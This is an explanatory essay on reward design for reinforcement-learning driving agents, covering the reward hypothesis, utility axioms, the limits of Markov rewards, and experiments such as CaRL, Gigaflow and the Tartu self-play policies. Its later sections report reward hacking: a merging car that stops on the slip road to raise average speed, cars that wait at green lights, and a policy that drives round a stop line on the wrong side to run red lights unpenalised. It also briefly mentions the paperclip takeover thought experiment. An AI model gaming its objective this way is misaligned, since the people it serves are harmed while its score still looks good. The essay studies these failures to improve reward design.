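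Written weights have the advantage that other people can examine them. Knox and colleagues could calculate how much crash risk driving rewards allowed because they had the numbers. They couldn't have done this with a committee's unspoken judgement. Even things that seem to have no price can often be given one. The survey suggests that the fall in nearby house prices could put a value on the beauty of a view that a new railway line would block.

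But a decision shows how someone trades one criterion for another between particular options, while a weighted sum requires the same exchange rate everywhere. Someone who chooses C over A gives up 6 points of safety for 4 of speed, so at a constant rate, a point of speed must be worth at least 1.5 points of safety. If the same person also chooses C over B, a point of safety must be worth at least 1.5 points of speed. No constant rate satisfies both conditions, yet the choices make sense for someone who cares most about whichever score is lower.

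## Can every goal be written as one number in principle?

If someone judges each trip by the worse of its two scores, no weighted sum of the scores expresses that goal, but a different single number, the worse score, does. Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward, is much stronger than the claim that each goal can be expressed as some single number. It requires that one number rank policies, that this number be an average of scores for single trips, and that each trip's score be the sum of rewards for its steps. A goal can meet the first condition and fail the others.

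In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton make a different claim, about intelligence. They argue that abilities such as perception, language and social skill can all be understood as ways of maximising reward. In their example, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. Such an agent could be extremely capable even if nobody wanted the pebbles. For someone writing an objective for a car, the claim that matters is the reward hypothesis, which is about which goals a reward can express.

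### A reward for copying the right policy

If the goal is to behave like one particular policy, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a suitable reward always exists. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give a one-line proof in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Let π*(s) be the desired action in state s. The car receives +1 when it takes that action and −1 when it takes any other, so a car that copies π* gets the highest possible reward at every step.

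For trips that end, 0 and −1 are safer numbers. With +1 per correct step, a car close to its destination could turn back to the start, lose one point for the wrong turn and then collect the points for the whole route again, much like the circling bicycle. The corrected reward is

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi^*(s) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The expected return of π* is 0, and no policy can do better. A policy can equal it only by acting as π* does in every state it reaches, so every optimal policy drives exactly as π* does.

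The proof needs both conditions. If the desired policy gives way at random half the time, at least one of always giving way and never giving way has an expected return at least as high, so no reward of this kind makes the random policy the only best one. If drivers in two lanes take turns to merge, the right action depends on whether the car has just let somebody in, and a reward can't depend on that unless the state records it.

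This reward is useless to a designer who can't write the policy down, because computing it requires the right action for every situation. A designer who had those actions could install the policy without training. The reward also ranks imperfect policies badly. A car that signals late at three junctions gets a return of −3, while one that drives perfectly until it swerves into a pedestrian, ending the trip, gets −1.

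Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, regard this kind of ranking as essential because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to compare the flawed policies it does find. They therefore treat a task as a ranking of all policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, make the same point using a small grid with a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, walking into the fire and staying at the start both count simply as failures. The comparison between a car that crashes halfway and one that stays parked tests whether a driving reward also fails to distinguish between failures.

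### The four axioms

Ranking policies means ranking gambles, because one policy produces different trips with different probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences, under which one number per outcome is enough to rank every gamble. Here A, B and C are trips or gambles between trips.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
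|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view on whether two minutes saved outweigh a resident's broken sleep |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring the motorway to the coast road, the coast road to the town centre, and the town centre to the motorway |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of C to both A and B doesn't change which is better | Preferring the ring road to the town centre, but reversing this when snow may close both |
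| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a crash, however small, to arrive a minute earlier |

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that the chance event has already happened but nobody knows the result. If snow has closed both roads, the choice between them makes no difference. If it hasn't, the ring road is better. The possibility of snow is therefore no reason to choose the other road.

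Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every gamble as the person does. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so we can assign a utility of 1 to on-time arrival and 0 to a fatal crash. The person's answers then determine the other utilities. For example, we can ask what probability of on-time arrival would make a gamble between arriving and a fatal crash exactly as good as staying parked. If the answer is 0.9999999, that is the utility of staying parked. This procedure reverses the calculation by Knox and colleagues, who derived an indifference point from each objective.

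People give unreliable answers to questions about chances of one in ten million, so the procedure is hard to carry out. The theorem proves that the number exists, but not that anyone can find it. Someone who enjoyed crashes could also satisfy all four axioms, so satisfying them doesn't show that a person's preferences are good.

### From one score per trip to a sum of rewards

Under the assumptions so far, the utility function can score a whole trip in any way, including by the worse of two scores. Learning algorithms usually need a reward at each step, and the designer can always supply one by setting it equal to the change in utility at that step, as with the running totals. Bowling and colleagues point out that this makes the reward hypothesis true with no further axioms. But the reward then depends on everything that has happened up to that step, and a system with limited memory may not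 be able to compute it.

The practical question is when a *Markov reward* exists, meaning one that depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that a car first waits at a level crossing, a step we can call t, and that the trip then continues as A or as B. Write t·A for the wait followed by A. The axiom requires the wait to multiply the difference between the two continuations by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that doesn't depend on what the continuations are:

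$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

The axiom refers only to preferences between gambles. When γ(t) is 1, it requires a person to be indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives either the wait followed by A, or B alone. The other gives either the wait followed by B, or A alone. Both give the same chances of A, B and a wait, and they differ only in which outcome follows the wait. Someone who minds the wait more before a rough drive will not be indifferent.

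Rearranging the equation shows that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) is the same for every continuation h. That constant is the reward for the step:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

For a trip of three steps, applying this repeatedly gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃. If every γ is 1, this is the plain sum G, and if every γ is the same number below 1, it is the usual discounted return. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if such a reward and discount exist. On their reading, the reward hypothesis holds for exactly those goals that satisfy all five axioms.

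Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result. Their *memorylessness* axiom requires that the past doesn't affect which of two futures is better. Adding it to the original four axioms yields the same formula, except that the multiplier can be any positive number, even one above 1. A stronger axiom, *additivity*, fixes the multiplier at 1, which gives a plain sum. Suppose that after a near miss, the rest of the trip matters twice as much to a passenger. She still ranks the remaining routes as before, so her preferences are memoryless, but a plain sum can't represent them unless the state records the near miss.

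They also consider goals for which only the final state matters. The utility of a trajectory is then the potential of its last state minus that of its first, the same form that Ng, Harada and Russell used for safe shaping. Chess and tennis fit this description. Driving is closer to gymnastics and figure skating, which don't fit because judges score the whole performance.

### Goals that no step reward expresses

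Abel and colleagues study three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward can express. One of their counterexamples adapts easily to a shuttle that makes one outward and one return trip a day, each by Mill Lane or Park Road. Residents want the noise shared between the roads, so they accept any policy that uses each road once.

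Let M₁ and P₁ be the rewards for going out by Mill Lane and by Park Road, and M₂ and P₂ the rewards for coming back.

| Out | Back | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | Park Road | M₁ + P₂ | Yes |
| Park Road | Mill Lane | P₁ + M₂ | Yes |
| Mill Lane | Mill Lane | M₁ + M₂ | No |
| Park Road | Park Road | P₁ + P₂ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to M₁ + M₂ + P₁ + P₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of the four rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

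Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom, because the value of the return route depends on the outward one. The designer can fix it by recording the outward route in the state and rewarding a different road on the way back. The designer can also use more than one reward. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the shuttle, one reward could count trips along Mill Lane and another could count trips along Park Road, and a policy would be acceptable if both counts reached 1.

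The other counterexample concerns situations that never arise. Suppose that two cars never enter a tunnel, but only one of them would switch on its lights if it did. Their trips are identical, so their returns are too, and no reward can favour the better-prepared car. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that goals concern what happens. A safety engineer does care about the tunnel, but mainly because a road closure might one day send the car through it. If the expected return includes that rare diversion, it can differ between the two cars.

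Skalse and Abate examine three classes of task and conclude that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in any of them. For tasks with several criteria, each with its own reward, they consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on each criterion. They prove that if any Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too, so no Markov reward can reproduce a ranking that weighted sums cannot. They test four rules: strict priority between criteria, the worst expected return, the number of thresholds met, and maximising one criterion once another has reached a minimum. No Markov reward reproduces any of the four, except in degenerate cases such as when one criterion always has the lowest expected return.

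They compare this theorem with one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in which people take the place of criteria. Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of a group and of each member have expected-utility form, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the members are passengers, pedestrians and residents, anyone who accepts these premises has to give each person's utility a fixed weight.

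Under Skalse and Abate's strict standard, the reward must rank every pair of policies correctly, and the designer may not add information to the state. Three of their four rules give each policy a single number, such as its worst expected return, but that number isn't the expected sum of the rewards at each step.

A limit on risk also conflicts with the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small abstract example. In a driving version, the car should be as fast as possible while keeping its collision risk to at most 1 in a million trips. Policy A takes 10 minutes with a risk of 0.9 in a million, and policy B takes 8 minutes with a risk of 1.1 in a million. A is better, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the car uses a very cautious policy, with a risk of 0.1 in a million, on half of all trips, and A or B on the other half. The cautious trips lower the average risks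 to 0.5 and 0.6 in a million, both within the limit, so the mixture with B is better because it is faster.

Skalse and Abate illustrate attitudes to risk with a choice between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the certain 5. This preference is compatible with the four axioms, since a utility equal to the square root of the return gives 2.24 for the certain reward and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. But five extra points add 2.24 to the utility of someone who has none and only 0.68 to that of someone who already has 11, so no fixed reward for a step can reproduce this utility. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton write that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, which is true if the state includes the running total but generally not otherwise.

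Some attitudes to risk don't fit the four axioms either. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 point at random, then chooses whether to add another 0 or 1. The objective is the average return minus λ times its variance. If λ is above 2, the best plan is to add the opposite of the first result, so the total is always 1. An agent that can't remember the first result can't follow this plan, but once the state records that result, an ordinary reward can make the plan optimal. Still, no utility function reproduces the objective's full ranking of gambles, because an average of utilities can never place a gamble below both of its possible results. With λ at 3, a certain return of 1 scores 1 and a certain return of 2 scores 2, but an even chance of either scores 0.75.

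The last class, *modal* tasks, concerns what an agent could have done. Skalse and Abate's example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. Similarly, a car might have to stay within reach of a safe place to stop, even if it never stops there. On a fixed map, a designer could mark the stretches of road that meet this condition and reward the car for staying on them. If roadworks then close a lay-by, the markings will be wrong even though the instruction still makes sense.

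### Absolute priority for safety

Vamplew and colleagues give strict priority, or lexicographic order, as an example of a preference that no scalar can represent. Whether they are right depends on how finely the risks can vary. Suppose a car has only three possible policies, and safety comes strictly before time.

| Policy | Collisions per 10 million trips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 30 |
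| Normal | 2 | 20 |
| Brisk | 3 | 18 |

Strict priority ranks the policies in the order shown, and so does a weighted sum of minutes and collisions if one collision counts as more than 100 million minutes. At exactly 100 million, the normal policy's extra risk cancels the ten minutes it saves. For any finite list of policies, the weighted sum gives the same ranking as strict priority if the weight on a collision is greater than the largest difference in time divided by the smallest difference in risk.

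A real car can adjust its speed and following distance continuously, so there is no smallest difference in risk. If one collision counts as much as 200 million minutes, an extra collision risk of one in a billion counts as much as 0.2 minutes. A car that minimises the weighted sum will accept that risk to save a whole minute, which strict priority forbids. Giving collisions more weight doesn't remove this failure, but makes it occur at a smaller difference in risk.

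Replacing the weighted sum with another formula doesn't help. Suppose every level of risk within some range is possible, and at each level the trip can take either 20 or 30 minutes. The faster trip must score higher, so each level of risk has a gap between its two scores. The gaps can't overlap, because both trips at a lower risk must outscore both trips at a higher one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of risk needs a different one. But there aren't enough fractions, because they can all be arranged in a single endless list and the levels of risk in a continuous range can't.

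Strict priority breaks the continuity axiom. Let A be a prompt arrival, B an arrival one minute later and C a collision. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. Under strict priority, a gamble with any chance of a collision is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of one is simply A, which is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped this axiom in 1953 and obtained a utility with several dimensions instead of a single number.

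Probably no one who drives has such a priority. A person who put avoiding collisions strictly first would never drive to the beach, because staying at home has a lower risk of a collision. People who know the accident statistics still drive for pleasure. They might regard this as a lapse, and Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's goals from their often irrational behaviour. But a manufacturer can't reasonably treat every trip as a lapse, and a car with this priority would stay parked whenever parking was safer. For ordinary driving, a very large but finite penalty for collisions seems a better description of what people want.

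Narrower priorities are more plausible. A passenger may refuse to let the car knowingly hit a pedestrian, however much time it would save. Because this refusal concerns a near-certain harm rather than a tiny change in risk, a large finite penalty has the same effect. Someone else may ignore risks below a certain level and refuse all trade-offs above it. That person would accept any delay for the smallest reduction in a risk just above that level, but not even a second's delay to reduce a risk just below it.

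### Values without a common measure

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the completeness axiom. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and it isn't obvious what measure would apply to both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The paper cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, one route may be better for residents' sleep and another better for punctuality, without either being better overall.

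Having no preference in this sense differs from indifference. If a designer is indifferent between the two routes, making one a second faster should lead them to prefer it, whereas a designer who can't compare sleep with punctuality will probably still be unable to choose.

The car has to take one of the routes, but this doesn't require a complete ranking, because the choice can be arbitrary rather than a judgement that one route is better. A reward function doesn't distinguish arbitrary comparisons from considered ones. If it scores the route past one row of houses slightly higher, the optimiser will send the car past those houses every night, although nobody decided that their residents should bear all the noise. A designer who recognised the choice as arbitrary might have alternated the routes or asked the residents.

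A reward can still be useful when some values are incomparable. Abel and colleagues allow a task to be a partial ranking, so the reward has to match only the comparisons the designer made and can order the remaining pairs in any consistent way. *Three Dogmas* recommends keeping rewards while being clear about what they exclude, and considering other ways to state goals.

Its other objection is to independence, which conflicts with a pattern of choices known as the Allais paradox. In a driving version, a passenger might accept a much rougher ride to cut the chance of missing a flight from 1% to zero, but not to cut it from 50% to 49%. If the utilities of comfort and punctuality are added together, expected utility gives both reductions the same value. A designer has to decide whether the passenger's attachment to certainty is a mistake or part of what she wants from the trip.

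### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton accept that an agent may have several objectives, but argue that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them. They treat multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one. This is formally correct, but a deployed system still has to choose, and one rule they suggest for choosing is a utility function, which again reduces the objectives to a single number.

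They also draw on biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, yet it has produced animals with many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Dopamine, the most obvious candidate for a single reward signal in the brain, seems to reflect the difference between expected and actual reward. Parts of the prefrontal cortex may represent the value of different things on something like a common scale, but their relative values change with context, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal.

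Changing exchange rates are evidence against fixed weights but not against a single number. A reward function can take hunger as an input, just as a car's reward function can give a charging stop a higher value when the battery is low. The example of evolution also gives some support to the view that a single number is enough, because selection for one thing produced creatures that balance many. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a scalar reward might develop internal objectives of its own, but they think it more practical for designers to build them in.

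Other critics find the claim about intelligence empty. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complains that Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The copying reward gives this complaint some support, because any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state maximises some reward, clever or stupid. The fact that an intelligent agent maximises a reward therefore explains little about its intelligence. The claim has more content if it means that simple rewards in a rich environment will produce intelligence, as in the pebble example, but that is a prediction about learning, which no theorem about preferences can confirm or refute.

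Vamplew and colleagues see danger in the pebble example, which closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Their objection is compatible with the claim that reward is enough for intelligence, and is strongest if that claim is true. If a crude reward can produce great skill, skill is no evidence that the reward was right. A car could become very good at predicting pedestrians because prediction helps it arrive sooner, even though its objective allows far more collisions than the pedestrians would accept.

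## What do systems learn from long and short objectives?

An optimiser gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out, such as residents' sleep. Designers can add a term for every attribute they think of, but each extra term may give the car another way to earn reward without driving well. Both problems have occurred in recent driving experiments.

### What happens to an omitted attribute

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) work out how much harm can result when an objective omits things a person cares about. In their model, a person cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and all of them compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The designer's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

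Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an objective omits some attributes and the optimiser keeps improving its score until the outcome settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it, use the freed resources to improve an attribute the objective includes, and score higher.

The harm depends on how low the minimum is and on how much the person minds. Suppose x is speed and y is quiet, their sum can't exceed 10, and either can fall as low as −b. Let the person's utility be

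$$U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}$$

so that each further loss of speed or quiet hurts more than the last. The best balance is 5 of each, with a utility of about −0.01. An optimiser that maximises x alone chooses y = −b and x = 10 + b. With b = 3 the utility is about −20, and with b = 6 it is about −400. If the utility were simply x + y, the same behaviour would do no harm, because the total would stay at 10.

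Under the second part of the theorem, the harm can have no limit if, for every level of utility, the set of possible outcomes that reach it is closed and bounded. Any objective that omits an attribute can then push utility below any given level, provided the minimum values are low enough. Only the first of the two utility functions meets the closed-and-bounded condition.

The model only partly fits driving. A car can make only so much noise, so the loss of quiet has a limit. Some omitted attributes also help the car earn reward, so there is no incentive to sacrifice them. Even where there is an incentive, the optimiser has to be good enough to find a way to gain reward by sacrificing them.

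Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the optimiser's ability matters. In one of their traffic simulations, a learning system controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway. The researchers wanted short average journey times but rewarded high average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car couldn't complete its journey.

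For example, suppose 20 cars all travel at 12 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops instead, the other 19 travel at 14, and the average speed rises to 13.3 even though one car never arrives. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the reward.

### Waiting at a green light

Roach, a reinforcement-learning planner for the CARLA simulator, had a longer reward. It summed terms for how closely the car matched a desired speed, position and orientation, all set by handwritten rules. When Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues rebuilt Roach for *CaRL* (2025), they found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights.

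The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward there. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Suppose a light is red for 20 seconds and green for 5, and the speed term gives one point a second for matching the desired speed exactly and nothing for standing still when the car should move. A car that never leaves earns 20 points every 25 seconds without risking a collision. A car that drives on can earn at most 25 points in that time. Waiting earns more until the car can drive well, because a car still learning to drive that crashes after 10 seconds earns at most 10 points and then nothing more.

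Jaeger and colleagues saw this behaviour after about two million training samples. It eventually disappeared in many training runs, but the fully trained cars still slowed down when approaching a green light. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up to 5 after passing it. The researchers presume it slowed down to catch the next red light.

Roach's position term caused a different problem. A route-finding program chose the car's lane and the exact places to change lanes in advance, and a training run ended if the car strayed 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. The car therefore had to change lanes at those places even when another vehicle was in the way. It sometimes stopped on a fast road to wait for a gap, but often it collided instead.

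Removing the rule from the reward didn't solve this problem. When Jaeger and colleagues allowed the car to leave the planned lane, it still followed that lane most of the time, because its input map showed the whole planned route. It began to choose its own lanes only after the researchers hid the route everywhere except at junctions. The car then had fewer collisions but sometimes took the wrong turning.

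### A reward with one source of points

CaRL, the system that Jaeger and colleagues built to replace Roach, earns points only for progress along its route. The reward at step t is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each $p_t$ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, which equals 1 unless the car breaks a "soft" rule such as the speed limit. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the run. T is a terminal penalty of 1 point for a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 for everything else.

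A route contains 100 points in total, so the car can't gain by waiting for more. No handwritten rule specifies the right speed or lane. A car that completes its route without an infraction earns the highest possible reward and CARLA driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions.

The two measures can disagree about imperfect drives, however. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and a parked car earns 0. CaRL's reward therefore fails the same test as seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues examined. The points lost in a crash also depend on where it happens. A car that hits a pedestrian one metre before the end of a one-kilometre route loses only 1.1 points. Hitting a pedestrian also carries the same terminal penalty as running a red light.

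Discounting further reduces what the car loses by crashing. CaRL multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, and a step in CARLA training lasts a tenth of a second. At the car's average test speed of 16.4 km/h on a one-kilometre route, its future progress is worth at most about 4.6 points at any moment. The car therefore loses less than 6 points by crashing, however much of the route remains.

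Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that a policy early in training will still start driving. They also keep penalty factors above zero for rules that such a policy can't help breaking, such as those on comfort, because otherwise it would earn no reward to learn from. These choices make learning easier, but they also set the trade-off between progress and infractions. A factor of 0.5 for speeding would make a metre driven too fast worth half a metre driven lawfully, and a factor of 0.9 would make it worth nine tenths. Although the formula has only one source of points, its designers still had to decide which infractions end a run, which ones reduce the reward, and by how much.

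The reward has no explicit term for travel time either. Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to make the car hurry, so the discount factor, a setting of the learning algorithm, determines how heavily travel time counts.

A reward can also be too short to produce driving. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier reward that only penalised collisions and leaving the road. If other traffic reacts to the car, the car can avoid both penalties and earn the best possible score by staying parked. The car still learned to drive because its designers also trained it to imitate human drivers, and because the other cars in their simulator replayed recorded movements and would hit a stationary vehicle.

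### Larger batches reverse the ranking

PPO, the algorithm used to train with both rewards, repeatedly adjusts the policy using *mini-batches* of recorded driving steps. Larger mini-batches make these adjustments less noisy and let engineers spread the work over many simulators. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on each reward with two mini-batch sizes and measured their average driving score.

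| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach: several added terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL: route completion with penalties | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Each figure is the mean of five training runs, and the number after the ± sign is the standard deviation across those runs. The tests used 36 routes, each one to two kilometres long with 5 to 21 staged dangerous situations.

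With small batches, the long reward worked better, as expected given its frequent feedback. With large batches, cars trained on it got stuck standing still on many routes. A car that stands still in the right place, facing the right way, still earns the position and orientation rewards, and only its speed reward is lower. By the end of training, the cars had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesise that the noise in small batches helps the algorithm escape such habits.

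The CaRL and Roach rewards produced similar scores, 38 and 34, when each was used with its better batch size. Other training settings affected the score more than the choice of reward did. Roach scored 22 with its designers' published settings, and Jaeger and colleagues raised this to 34 by using settings from research on Atari video games, without changing the reward.

The short reward helped mainly by allowing much larger training runs. Jaeger and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 300 million samples and the batch size from 1,024 to 16,384, and the score rose from 31 to 64. The starting score was 31, not 38, because they had also given the car a wider but coarser view of its surroundings and hidden most of the planned route, which made the task harder to learn at first.

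The final version of CaRL beat the other learning systems in the comparison. A system trained to imitate a rule-based planner scored about 62, and Roach, with its original settings and 10 million samples, scored 22. The rule-based planner itself scored 73. All these systems received exact information about surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, but the rule-based planner also received advance notice of which dangerous situation was coming and had special rules for some of these situations. It drove more slowly than CaRL, at 12.5 km/h on average, and hit other vehicles half as often.

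On the nuPlan benchmark, a longer reward scored higher. CaRL's original reward needed an added bonus for every moment without a major infraction, because each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. With this reward, the car scored 90.6 in traffic that reacted to it. Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version whose reward combined progress with time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, weighted as in nuPlan's own score. It scored 93.1, but it also had twice as much training data.

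In early experiments in CARLA, the same additive reward made driving worse, because a parked car earns the full reward for comfort, lawful speed and distance from danger. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it can't avoid driving, and it may be hit if it stops in front of replayed traffic. Whether the added terms led the car to stay still therefore depended on how each run began and what the other cars did.

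### Ten terms with random weights

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) use Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple, to train one neural network to control every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in simulated traffic. They call its reward minimalistic, although it is a weighted sum of ten terms: reaching waypoints and the destination, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, alignment with the lane, lane centring, forward movement, reversing, stop lines and time.

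At the start of each episode, every simulated driver receives its own set of reward weights as an input, most of them random. Every driver gains 1 point for reaching a waypoint. For a collision, it loses between 0 and 3 points, depending on the driver, plus a tenth of a point for each metre per second of speed. Drivers can't see one another's weights, so a careful driver has to cope with others that lose few or no points for crashing, that run red lights or that occasionally drive against the traffic.

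An engineer can change the trained car's driving style by adjusting the weights, without retraining. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues lowered the weight on red lights, the car became more willing to run them. The engineer can therefore compare the effects of different weights before choosing. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the method may need more training data, because the network has to learn many driving styles. Gigaflow trained on a trillion samples and scored 93.8 on nuPlan, while a version of CaRL scored 93.1 with a thousandth as many samples. Training the two took similar computing resources, since Gigaflow's simulator runs much faster.

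Gigaflow's policy trained over 1.6 billion kilometres without any human driving data and beat the best earlier results on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. In a separate test among copies of itself, with weights that favoured safety, it drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That figure isn't comparable with human accident rates, because the other drivers were all cautious copies and each car perceived vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which gave it an extra safety margin.

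The safety weights were not strict. A collision at 10 metres per second carried an explicit penalty of 4 points, the value of four waypoints, yet cars with these weights almost never crashed.

Some of the good behaviour came from the design of the simulated world. Gigaflow discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 for every 0.3 seconds, so waiting at a red light lowers the value of all later rewards. Suppose the rest of a trip is worth 4 points and running the light carries a penalty of 1 point. Waiting 10 seconds loses about 0.13 points, so waiting scores higher. Waiting two minutes loses about 1.3 points, so running the light scores higher. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting red lights in training to 10 seconds. The objective still favours running a sufficiently long light, but the cars met none in training. The trained cars also waited at the longer lights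 that they occasionally met in the benchmarks.

### The attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They aim to eventually run a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and trained two policies on a detailed map of the city. Their reward has eight terms, nearly all similar to Gigaflow's. In the table, w is a driver's random weight and v is speed in metres per second.

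| Event | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 1 | 0.25 |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1v), w from 0 to 3 | −w(1 + 0.1v), w from 0 to 1 |
| Leaving the road | −w, w from 0 to 3 | −w(1 + 0.1v), w from 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −w, w from 0 to 1 | −w, w from 0 to 1 |
| Uncomfortable driving | Small penalty per step | Small penalty per step |
| Lane position and direction | Two small terms | Two small terms |
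| Moving forward | Small reward | Small reward |
| Reversing | Small penalty | None |
| Time spent moving | Very small penalty | None |

On CARLA's older set of test routes, the two Tartu policies had driving scores of 30 and 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Milder penalties in the Tartu reward can't easily explain the gap. At the largest weights, the penalty for running a red light equals the reward for one waypoint in Gigaflow and four in Tartu. The penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second equals the reward for four waypoints in Gigaflow and eight in Tartu. The comparison is rough because the waypoints are spaced differently, but the Tartu reward is at least nominally stricter relative to progress.

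Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by one of the policies and estimate that about 84% occurred because the training reward and the CARLA benchmark define a violation differently. The reward penalised the car if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has already crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

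The other 16% were reward hacking. The stop line covered only the lane that led into the junction, so the car drove around it on the wrong side of the road and then through the red light without a penalty. The designers had included red lights in the objective but measured the offence by whether the car touched the line. The bypass revealed that the objective omitted dangerous driving through the junction.

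Sisask and colleagues are puzzled that Gigaflow ran very few red lights in the same tests, since it seems to model the lights and the penalty in much the same way. A system trained on a reward with a loophole won't necessarily find or use it. Here the system with far more training appears to have exploited the loophole less, the reverse of what happened with the larger networks on the slip road.

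### Stop signs and pedestrians

The Tartu reward has no penalty for passing a stop sign. The city's map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and give-way signs, and give-way signs are much more common, so the researchers didn't want the car to stop at every line. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

| What happened | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was present, or the car had no need to interact with one | 62% |
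| The car gave way, but stopped before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

In most cases, then, the car broke the law without endangering anyone at that moment. It had learned from the collision penalty to give way when another vehicle was coming, and its reward did not depend on obeying the stop sign itself. Stop signs also protect against vehicles the driver hasn't seen, but the car trained with exact information about the nearest vehicles, so it had little need for that protection.

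In a further test on the Tartu map, Sisask and colleagues staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one case. The cars had learned to avoid one another without learning who has priority. This works among copies of the same system, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

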